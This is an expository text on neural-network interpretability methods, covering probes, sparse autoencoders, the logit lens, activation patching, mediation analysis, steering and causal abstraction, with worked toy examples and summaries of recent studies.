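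A language model converts the activations of its last layer into a score for every possible next token. An analyst using the logit lens applies this conversion to activations from earlier layers and looks at the highest-scoring tokens. If "12" scores highest partway through an arithmetic problem, the activations resemble those that would make the model write "12", but the model may not use the number.

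Sparse autoencoders address the problem of mixed activations. They approximate an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set:

x ≈ x̂ = c + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

Here the dⱼ are learned directions, often called features, the zⱼ are their strengths, most of which are zero, and c is a constant. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard training objective as minimising ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once.

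An autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model label them. The language model reads passages in which a feature was active and describes what they have in common. To score the label, researchers mark tokens in other passages and ask a language model to judge, from the label alone, whether the feature was active on them. The score measures how well the label predicts when the feature is active, not what the feature does to the output.

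### Early warnings

Researchers recognised some of these limits early. A probe can score well by memorising the labels of individual words, so Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a comparison. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keeps it the same in every sentence. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, summarise the reasoning: the labels are random, so only the probe itself can learn them. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as

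selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 90% on the control task has a selectivity of only 7 percentage points. In tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that a control task removes the ambiguity of natural language, because in such a task "love" is always a noun or always a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probe read activations from a randomised model, so this accuracy doesn't depend on the probe alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. Even if the activations encode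 a property, the network may not use it.

Amnesic probing tests for use by intervening. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property such as part of speech from a language model's activations and measured the change in its word predictions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out four questions for the method:

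1. Do the activations contain the property?
2. Does the model predict words less well once the property is gone?
3. Is the loss greater than after removing the same amount of random information?
4. Does adding the property back restore most of the performance?

Removing information about one property can also remove other information that the network uses. The original procedure trains a probe, deletes the direction the probe relies on, and repeats until no probe beats guessing. If it were used to remove income from the first loan network, it would delete h₂ and then h₁, because postcode also predicts income. The decisions would change even though the network doesn't use income. The 2025 paper tests two procedures intended to remove the target more precisely.

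Researchers also disputed whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that very different attention weights could often produce the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights separately for each prediction instead of training a model to produce them. They added that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one expects of an explanation.

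### Good labels on random networks

Label scores at first seemed to support sparse autoencoders. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) reported that sparse autoencoder features consistently scored higher than baselines, especially in early layers. But the baselines were other ways of dividing up a trained network, so the comparison doesn't show whether an untrained network would score just as well.

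In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random parameters. In the largest model, the label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. When the researchers instead gave each token fresh random noise as its input, the scores fell almost to chance. In the smallest models, the trained versions had a clearer advantage over the random ones.

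A random network can get good label scores because it preserves patterns in its input. If a feature is active whenever a certain word appears, "this word" is an accurate label, whether or not the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts. They claim that a high average score isn't enough to show that autoencoders have found learned computations, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

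Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. In three baselines, they fixed the features' directions at random, kept them close to random starting values, or fixed the weights that determine when each feature is active. The baselines scored 0.87 on labels, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained autoencoders 0.72, so even a test based on interventions did not distinguish them.

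One baseline is less random than it sounds because it leaves considerable room for learning. It lets each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its starting point stays at or above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction within this limit can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a target at right angles to its starting point.

They tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. All four accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features.

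### The dead salmon test

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, and at a 5% threshold about one test in twenty gives a positive result on pure noise.

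Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has a similar problem. In a randomly initialised language model, they found activations that correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests addresses correlations that arise by chance, but it doesn't help when a result is far above chance and still no better than the same method would produce on a random network.

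They therefore propose testing each finding against null models, which are networks that lack the mechanism in question:

1. Choose a statistic T, such as probe accuracy, and compute its value T_obs for the trained network.
2. Build B null networks, for example by giving the same architecture new random weights.
3. Apply the whole interpretability method to each null network, which gives values T₁ to T_B.
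4. Compute p = (1 + the number of null networks with T_b ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 null networks match or beat the trained one, p = 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 null networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The null networks need no training, so the test can take little compute. The choice of null determines what is tested. Randomising every weight tests whether training contributed anything. Randomising only the later layers tests whether those layers add anything beyond the word embeddings, the model's initial representation of each token.

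Méloux and colleagues ran the test with 100 null networks on three probing tasks. Probes for sentiment in BERT, an older language model, did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than probes on random networks only in the middle layers.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia's activations. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, while passing them through the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the trained model was clearly better than the null models. Training had therefore added geographical information, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

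The test shows whether the trained network contains more decodable information than a null network, but not whether the output depends on that information. In the first loan network, postcode is the only input that affects the decision, but random layers would often preserve it too, so a probe for postcode could fail the test. Training might also produce an activation that no later layer uses, and a probe on that activation could pass. Méloux and colleagues list this mismatch between the measured quantity and the claim as an error separate from sampling noise.

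### Hidden thoughts that look like reasoning

A June 2026 study compares readable patterns with the effects of removing them. Many language models solve problems by writing out intermediate steps. Latent reasoning models replace some or all of these steps with activations, called latent thoughts. At each thought position, the model feeds an activation vector back into itself as the next input instead of outputting a word.

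*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) studies two such models, Coconut and CODI. Coconut learns through a curriculum that gradually replaces written steps with latent thoughts, while CODI learns to compress written reasoning into latent thoughts. Earlier researchers had claimed that Coconut's thoughts carry out a breadth-first search, which examines all the options at one depth of a graph before going deeper. They had also claimed that CODI's thoughts work as a scratchpad for intermediate results in arithmetic.

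Aswal and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on each task. They compared Coconut and CODI with two main controls:

- The control without recurrence follows Coconut's curriculum, but its thought positions contain fixed learned tokens, so no thought feeds into the next.
- The altered-curriculum control keeps Coconut's recurrence, but 30% of the time it trains on a different stage of the curriculum from the scheduled one.

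They also examined an untuned GPT-2 and a version trained to write out its reasoning.

#### The search pattern

In the graph task, a model must follow links between concepts to reach a target. After each thought, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each candidate at the corresponding depth. If Coconut searches, the probability should start spread over several candidates and then concentrate on those that lead to the target.

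Coconut showed this pattern. The correct candidate was the most probable in 65% of problems after one thought and in 93% after four. The control without recurrence showed the pattern at least as strongly, with the figure rising from 65% to 97%. In the altered-curriculum control, which does have recurrence, the figure fell from 91% to 71%. The results after four thoughts come from only 182 problems, because most graphs had fewer than two candidates at that depth.

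The pattern is therefore not specific to recurrence, so it is not evidence that feeding thoughts back into the model produces a search. This doesn't prove that Coconut performs no search, since the control might search by other means.

#### The scratchpad pattern

For arithmetic, the researchers applied the logit lens at each thought position and checked whether the decoded tokens included a correct intermediate result. For CODI, they did 70% to 75% of the time at every other position and less than 1% of the time at the positions in between. The rate also alternated for Coconut and the model trained on written reasoning, but less sharply. Over all positions, the control without recurrence had the highest rate, 62% compared with CODI's 42%, yet it solved far fewer problems.

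Except at the first position, CODI's results rarely appeared at the position matching their place in the written solution. Aswal and colleagues take this as evidence against an ordered scratchpad. However, their measure requires each thought to match the step with the same number, so a model that wrote its results in order but used only every second position would also score poorly.

The mismatch between readability and accuracy was larger when the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model. Correct intermediate results appeared at 73% of Coconut's thought positions and 9% of those in the altered-curriculum control, but Coconut solved 33% of the problems and the control solved 52%.

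#### Removing the thoughts

The researchers then removed all the latent thoughts from the trained GPT-2 models and tested them again on 500 graph problems and 1,319 arithmetic problems:

| Model | Graph: with thoughts | Graph: without | Arithmetic: with thoughts | Arithmetic: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Control without recurrence | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
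| Altered-curriculum control | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

Removing Coconut's thoughts changed its accuracy on graph problems by only one problem in 500, so the model did not need the thoughts containing the apparent search to reach its answers. On arithmetic, Coconut lost most of its accuracy, so its thoughts clearly mattered there. But the loss doesn't show that the model used them as a scratchpad, because removing them also takes away computing steps that the model was trained with.

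The altered-curriculum control did better on arithmetic without its thoughts. It solved 184 problems only without the thoughts and 74 only with them, so the thoughts influenced its answers but on balance made them worse. With Llama, the same control's score fell slightly without the thoughts, from 51.7% to 49.4%.

Attention weights were also a poor guide to whether a model used its thoughts. On graph problems, the control without recurrence put considerable attention on its thoughts when it began its answer, but removing them made almost no difference. Even the untuned GPT-2, which had never learned to use thought positions, put considerable attention on them when the researchers inserted them.

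A model can also use its latent thoughts even if it can perform well without them. To test this, Aswal and colleagues amplified the parts of each thought to which the model's error was most sensitive. On graph problems, strong amplification changed many more of Coconut's answers than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that a thought's influence is a matter of degree. The amplification test is weaker evidence about normal operation than the removal test, because it multiplied activations by up to 100, pushing them far outside their usual range. Aswal and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that they studied small models with only six latent thoughts.

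### When observation is enough

Observational tools remain useful, partly because they take little computation. An analyst can record a network's activations once and train many probes on them, while each internal intervention requires running at least part of the network again. A large network also has too many combinations of activations to intervene on them all, so researchers need a way to choose among them. If a probe finds income in h₂, they have a reason to overwrite h₂ and see whether the decisions change. Méloux and colleagues exempt this kind of exploratory work from their proposed standards because it is meant to generate hypotheses, not test them.

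Some purposes don't require a causal claim. Suppose a company wants to flag conversations in which users ask a chatbot for help with fraud. If a probe on the chatbot's activations reliably identifies these conversations, the company can send them to a human reviewer, whether or not the chatbot uses the same information to write its replies.

The company still needs the correlation to last. A probe that reads income from the postcode activation is 90% accurate while income follows postcode, but its accuracy would fall to 50% if the two became unrelated. Regular checks on newly labelled cases can detect such a change. To make the chatbot refuse these requests by altering the activations the probe reads, the company has to know whether changing them affects the replies, which the probe's accuracy doesn't show.

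## What does changing a network's internal activations show?

Changing an activation and letting the rest of the network run shows whether the output can depend on that activation. But the result holds only for the inputs and replacement values the researcher tried, and it can mislead if the change puts the network into a state it never reaches in normal use.

### Ablation

An ablation overwrites an activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the activation's average over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its value on another, randomly chosen input.

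The choice of replacement value matters even in the first loan network, where h₁ carries the postcode, h₂ carries income and the output equals h₁. Setting h₁ to 0 turns every approval in postcode 1 into a rejection but changes nothing in postcode 0, where h₁ was already 0. Setting h₁ to its mean of 0.5 produces an output of 0.5, which is neither an approval nor a rejection. Resampling h₁ reverses about half of the decisions in each postcode.

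In their guide *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider replacing an activation with its mean slightly more principled than replacing it with zero, since zero has no special meaning as an activation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports another argument, that both zeros and means take a network too far from the activations it could have. The network has produced a resampled value before, although that value may never have occurred together with the other activations in the run.

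### Activation patching

Ablation removes everything that an activation carries. If ablating a component stops a language model from completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", the component might recognise the landmark, or it might only register that the sentence is in English. Activation patching narrows this down by comparing two prompts that differ in one respect:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
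2. In the corrupted run, the model reads "The Louvre is in" and favours "Paris".
3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its saved clean value. The later layers compute from the new value.
4. The researcher compares the outputs and repeats the patched run for other activations.

If a patch changes the answer from Paris to Rome, the patched activation carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. A different second prompt would test for different information. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using an Italian translation of the first prompt to find where the model represents the language.

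Researchers usually measure the output with the logit difference z, which here is the model's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris". Dividing by the difference between the clean and corrupted runs gives a normalised effect:

normalised effect = (z_patched − z_corrupted) / (z_clean − z_corrupted)

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it completely restored the clean answer. If z is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run, the effect is 4.5/6 = 0.75.

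Probabilities are a less reliable measure. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a token's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference can also mislead. The corrupted model strongly favours "Paris", so a patch that merely damages the model can lower the score for "Paris" and look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the scores of the individual answers as well.

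A researcher can also patch in the opposite direction, inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the answer breaks. Researchers usually call this "noising" and call patching to restore the answer "denoising". For noising, the numerator becomes z_clean − z_patched. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that rate other models' answers, uses this scale, on which 1 means the patch removes the model's preference completely.

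### Path patching

Patching component A normally changes the input to every later component that uses A's output. Path patching sends the patched value to only one chosen component, while the others receive the original.

If patching component A changes the output, A may work entirely through another component, B, or it may affect the output directly while B reads A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching gives the same results in both cases. Path patching distinguishes them, because patching only the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second case.

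### Direct and indirect effects

Statisticians developed causal mediation analysis to divide the effect of a cause into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and a part that doesn't. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought this analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, which studied gender bias in GPT-2 and treated neurons and attention heads as mediators.

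One of their prompts is "The nurse said that". They measure bias by y, the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". For the nurse, GPT-2 gives 3.1% and 22.4%, so y is about 0.14. If "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, and y is about 13.1. Write z for the mediator's activation. The effects for this sentence are:

- Total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1 = 13.1/0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6
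- Direct effect = y(man, with z as for nurse) / y(nurse) − 1
- Indirect effect = y(nurse, with z as for man) / y(nurse) − 1

Vig and colleagues then average each effect over many sentences. The indirect effect is what activation patching measures.

In the smallest standard GPT-2, intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them. The effects of single heads also nearly added up, which isn't always true of network components. Across the models and datasets, the sum of the heads' effects differed from their joint effect by between 0.7% and 11.3%.

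### What removing and restoring establish

Suppose that activations A and B are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run, and that an output of 1 is the correct answer:

| Experiment | Output is A OR B | Output is A AND B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 |
| Clean run with A removed | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run with A restored | 1 | 0 |

If A and B are combined by OR, removing A alone doesn't change the output, because B is still 1, while restoring A alone restores the output. A researcher who only ablated one component at a time would conclude that neither A nor B matters. If they are combined by AND, removing A alone changes the output but restoring A alone has no effect, so a researcher who only restored one component at a time would miss both.

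Restoring A tests whether it is sufficient for the answer when everything else is as in the corrupted run. Removing A tests whether it is necessary when everything else is as in the clean run, and neither result implies the other.

The example also shows why direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Measured as a difference, the total effect of changing the input from corrupted to clean is 1. With OR, the indirect effect through A is 1, and the direct effect is also 1, because B still changes the output when A is held at 0. With AND, both are 0. Vig and colleagues called it surprising that the direct and indirect effects in GPT-2 summed to nearly the total effect.

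*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) argues that standard searches for circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task, can give incomplete results because they often detect OR gates only in part. It proposes combining noising with denoising to address this.

Even a successful restoration can miss part of the mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the two words together. If random words replace the prompt, restoring the neuron's output alone brings back "Prize", because the saved output already reflects what the head copied. Restoring the head alone fails, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron's output is therefore sufficient to bring back "Prize", even though the model needs the head to compute that output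 itself.

A more demanding test of sufficiency is to ablate everything except the proposed circuit. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) does this in a model of protein sequences by setting all other components to zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, looks for a pattern in which restoring the circuit brings the behaviour back, ablating the circuit destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect holds on new examples.

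### Steering

Steering adds a vector to an activation instead of replacing it:

h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength. To find v, researchers often average the activations on examples that show some behaviour and subtract the average on examples that don't. This method is observational, so v can reflect anything that correlates with the behaviour.

In the loan network, 90% of high-income applicants and 10% of low-income applicants live in postcode 1. The average activations (h₁, h₂) are (0.9, 1) for high incomes and (0.1, 0) for low ones, so the steering vector v for income is (0.8, 1). Adding v raises the output by 0.8, even though income doesn't affect the output. The experiment correctly shows that adding v makes approval more likely, but it would be wrong to infer from the vector's label that a higher income does too.

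### A readout tested by intervention

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, uses interventions to test whether words read from a model's activations are part of its unspoken reasoning. Most of its experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their readout, the Jacobian lens, refines the logit lens. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the last layer at the same and later positions in the text, then averaged the results over positions and 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. Multiplying an activation by J and converting the result into token scores produces a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, immediately or later. Because J averages effects across prompts, it doesn't show what an activation does on a particular prompt, so reading the list is still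 an observation.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model used it, the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant". The lens gives each word a direction in the space of activations. They measured how much of the activation lay along each word's direction, swapped the two amounts and left the rest unchanged. If the amounts were 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", they would subtract 4 units of the first direction and add 4 of the second. The swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

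They repeated the test on 50 questions that each required one unspoken intermediate step. The answer changed to match the new intermediate in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17%. The two swaps should take effect at the same depth if, as one might object, the "spider" direction contains some of the answer "8".

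The researchers also built a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They split the vector into a part made of lens directions, which typically accounted for 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. They then swapped each part on 90 questions:

| What the researchers swapped | Answer followed the swap |
|---|---|
| The words' lens directions | 60% |
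| The lens part of the independent vector | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held at its normal values | 6% |

Judging importance by variance would have led an analyst to pick the wrong part. The last row uses the logic of mediation analysis. Much of the remainder's effect disappeared when the lens part could not respond, so most of that effect passed through the lens part in later layers.

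Another experiment distinguished between information being present in a model and the model using it. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages without naming their language, and set several tasks. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it or simply continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the named language to French and the author from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the text in fluent Spanish. The readout looked much the same across the tasks, and only the intervention showed that "Spanish" had a different causal role in them.

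These swaps show that the lens directions are often sufficient to redirect an answer. To test whether they are also necessary, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. Doing this across a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on the multi-step questions to near zero but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions.

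The evidence is strong where the swaps worked, but even in the better models, the swaps failed on 30% of the questions. The lens covers only concepts with single-token names, so a failed swap may mean that the model represents the concept in some other way. The swaps also create combinations of activations that the model may never produce by itself.

### Activations that the network never produces

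Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily such combinations arise. Suppose a network's natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Then (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural, but taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues also found unnatural activations in practice, when they patched along average differences, used sparse autoencoder reconstructions or copied learned parts of an activation.

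An unnatural activation is harmless if the unnatural part has no effect on later layers. For example, if a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, adding any vector v with Wv = 0 doesn't change the result, because W(h + v) = Wh. An unnatural activation is harmful if it activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, because the intervention can then produce the expected answer through the wrong mechanism. Whether this matters depends on the claim being made, since a company that only wants to control a model may not mind which pathway produces the answer.

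Grant and colleagues propose an extra training objective that keeps altered activations close to natural ones. It reduced the divergence between the two in a language model with 7 billion parameters, without lowering the accuracy of the interventions. They call it an initial step because it discourages harmless divergence as well as harmful.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect the harmful cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt but could become active when an intervention pushed the later layers outside their usual range. They could tell whether a successful intervention had depended on a pathway by switching that pathway off.

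Distance from natural activations was a poor warning sign that an intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. Each detector's score is how often it ranked a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. On a task about gendered pronouns, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

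Their own test reruns the intervention with each neuron in the later layers restricted to the range it has in natural runs with the same output, and measures how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears. The score was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of range. It fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

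In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. This is reassuring only about that kind of failure, because in the models with planted pathways, the same check detected 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes that involved out-of-range neurons but at most 2.6% of those that involved unnatural combinations.

### Subspace patches and dormant pathways

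A researcher may patch one direction in an activation instead of the whole activation, hoping to isolate a single concept. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov and colleagues, shows how this can create an illusion. A version of its toy network can serve as a loan model with three activations:

- h₁ := Postcode, which no later step uses
- h₂ := 0, which is dormant because it is the same for everyone
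- h₃ := Postcode
- Approve := 2h₂ + h₃

Only h₃ carries the postcode to the decision. Suppose an applicant from postcode 0 has activations (0, 0, 0) and one from postcode 1 has activations (1, 0, 1). Copying the second applicant's value along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ changes the first applicant's activations to (½, ½, 0). The output becomes 2 × ½ = 1, an approval, because the patch converts part of the difference in h₁ into a change in h₂. The direction therefore appears to carry the postcode to the decision, although neither h₁ nor h₂ does so in normal use.

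One of the paper's checks removes the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, leaving only h₂ here. Both applicants have h₂ = 0, so copying it from one to the other changes nothing, which exposes the illusion.

In 2024, Wu and colleagues disputed both this interpretation and how common such cases are in real networks. Liu and Chen's results give each side some support. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a direction to copy by rewarding the desired answer. On the pronoun task, when planted pathways drove neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of the method's successes came mainly through those pathways. An optimiser will therefore use a hidden pathway if a convenient one exists. They also ran the search on an unmodified model, Pythia-6.9B, and made it avoid the most obvious direction and the one it had originally learned. It still succeeded 2,232 times, and none of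 these successes relied on out-of-range neurons. This fits the view that the genuine information is spread over many directions.

On GPT-2, adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of successes that came mainly through planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, and slightly lowered the success rate. The penalty did not fix this problem for searches that had to avoid the genuine directions. On the pronoun task, at least 92% of their remaining successes still came mainly through planted pathways that drove neurons out of range.

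A learned direction's effect can also be too large, exceeding the effect of the whole change in activations. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if a researcher splits a change in an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. If the weight on h₂ in the toy network were 4 instead of 2, copying the misleading direction would raise the output by 2, but copying all three activations would raise it by 1, because the rest of the change would lower it by 1.

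Tanyel and Ayvaz found the same pattern in real models. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying one learned direction just before the output changed the answer to a film-review question three times as much as copying the entire activation. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, from rewarding ever larger effects to matching the effect of the whole input. So a larger effect is not by itself better evidence that a learned direction isolates a concept. They recommend comparing the effect with that of copying the whole activation, which involves no learning.

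### Components that compensate

Ablation can underestimate a component's contribution because other components compensate for its removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which ablating one attention layer caused another layer to compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite its estimate that this compensation makes up for about 70% of the drop. At that rate, ablating a component that normally adds 10 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 3, and a researcher could mistake 3 for the component's normal contribution.

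Researchers can estimate the compensation by comparing the two numbers. The component's direct contribution is 10, so without compensation, ablating it would cause a change of −10. The actual change is −3, so other components supplied 7. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) made this kind of measurement for each attention head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was imperfect, so ablating them still had a small effect.

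A main component and its backup form an OR gate in which the second input switches on only when the first fails. Combining noising with denoising, as proposed in 2025, helps because restoring the main component in a corrupted run can reveal an influence that ablation hides. Holding later activations at their normal values, as the Anthropic researchers did, can also stop a backup from responding. But this is another intervention, and Liu and Chen warn that restricting later neurons may itself trigger compensation later in the network.

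### Steering vectors that move several concepts

The loan network's income vector changed decisions because it also contained postcode. Steering vectors in language models have similar side effects, which *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures in a table with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each behaviour that might change. Each entry is the slope of a line relating the column behaviour's score to the strength of steering for the row behaviour. A vector that affected only its target would have slopes near zero everywhere else in its row.

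*SteeringSafety* (2025) found that even the most effective methods for steering a model's refusals also changed its social behaviour. Side effects depended on the method as well as the target. When two methods steered Llama-3.1-8B away from one type of hallucination, one also reduced a second type, while the other increased it. A side effect doesn't show that two concepts are linked in the model, since another steering vector for the same target may not produce it.

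Steering only on inputs that meet some condition often reduced the side effects without making steering less effective. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) instead constrains the steering. The intended effect fell by at most about 1% on multiple-choice questions, which are a weaker test than free-form answers.

### Locating a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Hase and colleagues, tested whether the place where an intervention locates a fact in a network is the best place to edit it. They located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching in which researchers corrupt the prompt with random noise and look for the activations that restore the answer. They then edited the model's weights at different layers to change the fact. An edit's success was essentially unrelated to where causal tracing had located the fact,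 and this held across several models, editing methods and ways of locating facts.

In the loan network, ablating h₂ has no effect, so no localisation method based on interventions would select it. Yet an engineer could make the network approve everyone with a high income by changing the output weight on h₂ from 0 to 1 and approving whenever the total is at least 1. Tracing finds the route that information takes now, so it can miss places where an edit would create a new one.

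Observational measurements can be equally poor guides to controlling a model. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested across 50 behaviours whether steering worked better when the activations for positive and negative examples were further apart. The distance accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in steering performance.

The Anthropic study had more success in predicting the effect of an intervention. In a test of 192 swaps, a swap was more likely to work when the original concept was strongly present in the lens beforehand. Country names were the most strongly present and the easiest to swap, while number words were the least present and the hardest to swap. However, the researchers changed the same directions they had measured, and only for the length of a run, whereas Hase and colleagues were looking for weights they could edit to change a fact permanently.

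## Can interventions show which algorithm a network carries out?

Interventions can rule out many algorithms as descriptions of what a network does, but they rarely leave just one. How many remain depends partly on how freely the researcher can match the steps of an algorithm to parts of the network.

Anyone with a network's weights can trace every multiplication it performs. But as a Stanford AI Lab blog post points out, we can't tell from this trace whether the network treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy. To answer these questions, researchers look for a simpler algorithm whose steps correspond to what happens inside the network.

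### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and never makes a mistake. A researcher suspects that it works in two steps:

- S := a + b
- Output := S + c

These equations form a small structural causal model. The model is a causal abstraction of the network if the researcher can match its variables to parts of the network so that intervening on a variable has the same effect as intervening on the matching part. Researchers call the matching an alignment.

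Say the researcher aligns S with an activation h. An interchange intervention tests this alignment. It is a form of activation patching in which the algorithm predicts the result:

1. Run the algorithm on a base input, (1, 2, 3). S is 3 and the output is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6). S is 9.
3. Run it on the base input again, but set S to 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Do the same in the network. Save h from the source run, overwrite h with that value in the base run, and check whether the output changes from 6 to 12.

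If the output stays at 6, it doesn't depend on h here. An output of 15 would suggest that h carries the whole total, and 9 would suggest that it carries only one of the three numbers.

An output of 12 supports the hypothesis but doesn't confirm it. If h carried b + c, the patch would bring in 11, and adding a = 1 would also give 12. If h carried a + c, the patch would bring in 10, and adding b = 2 would again give 12. All three hypotheses predict 12 because each number in the source input is exactly 3 more than its counterpart in the base input. The Stanford post uses (1, 3, 5) as the base input with the same source, and for that pair the hypotheses a + b, b + c and a + c predict 14, 12 and 13 respectively.

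Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's:

accuracy = matching outputs / swaps tested

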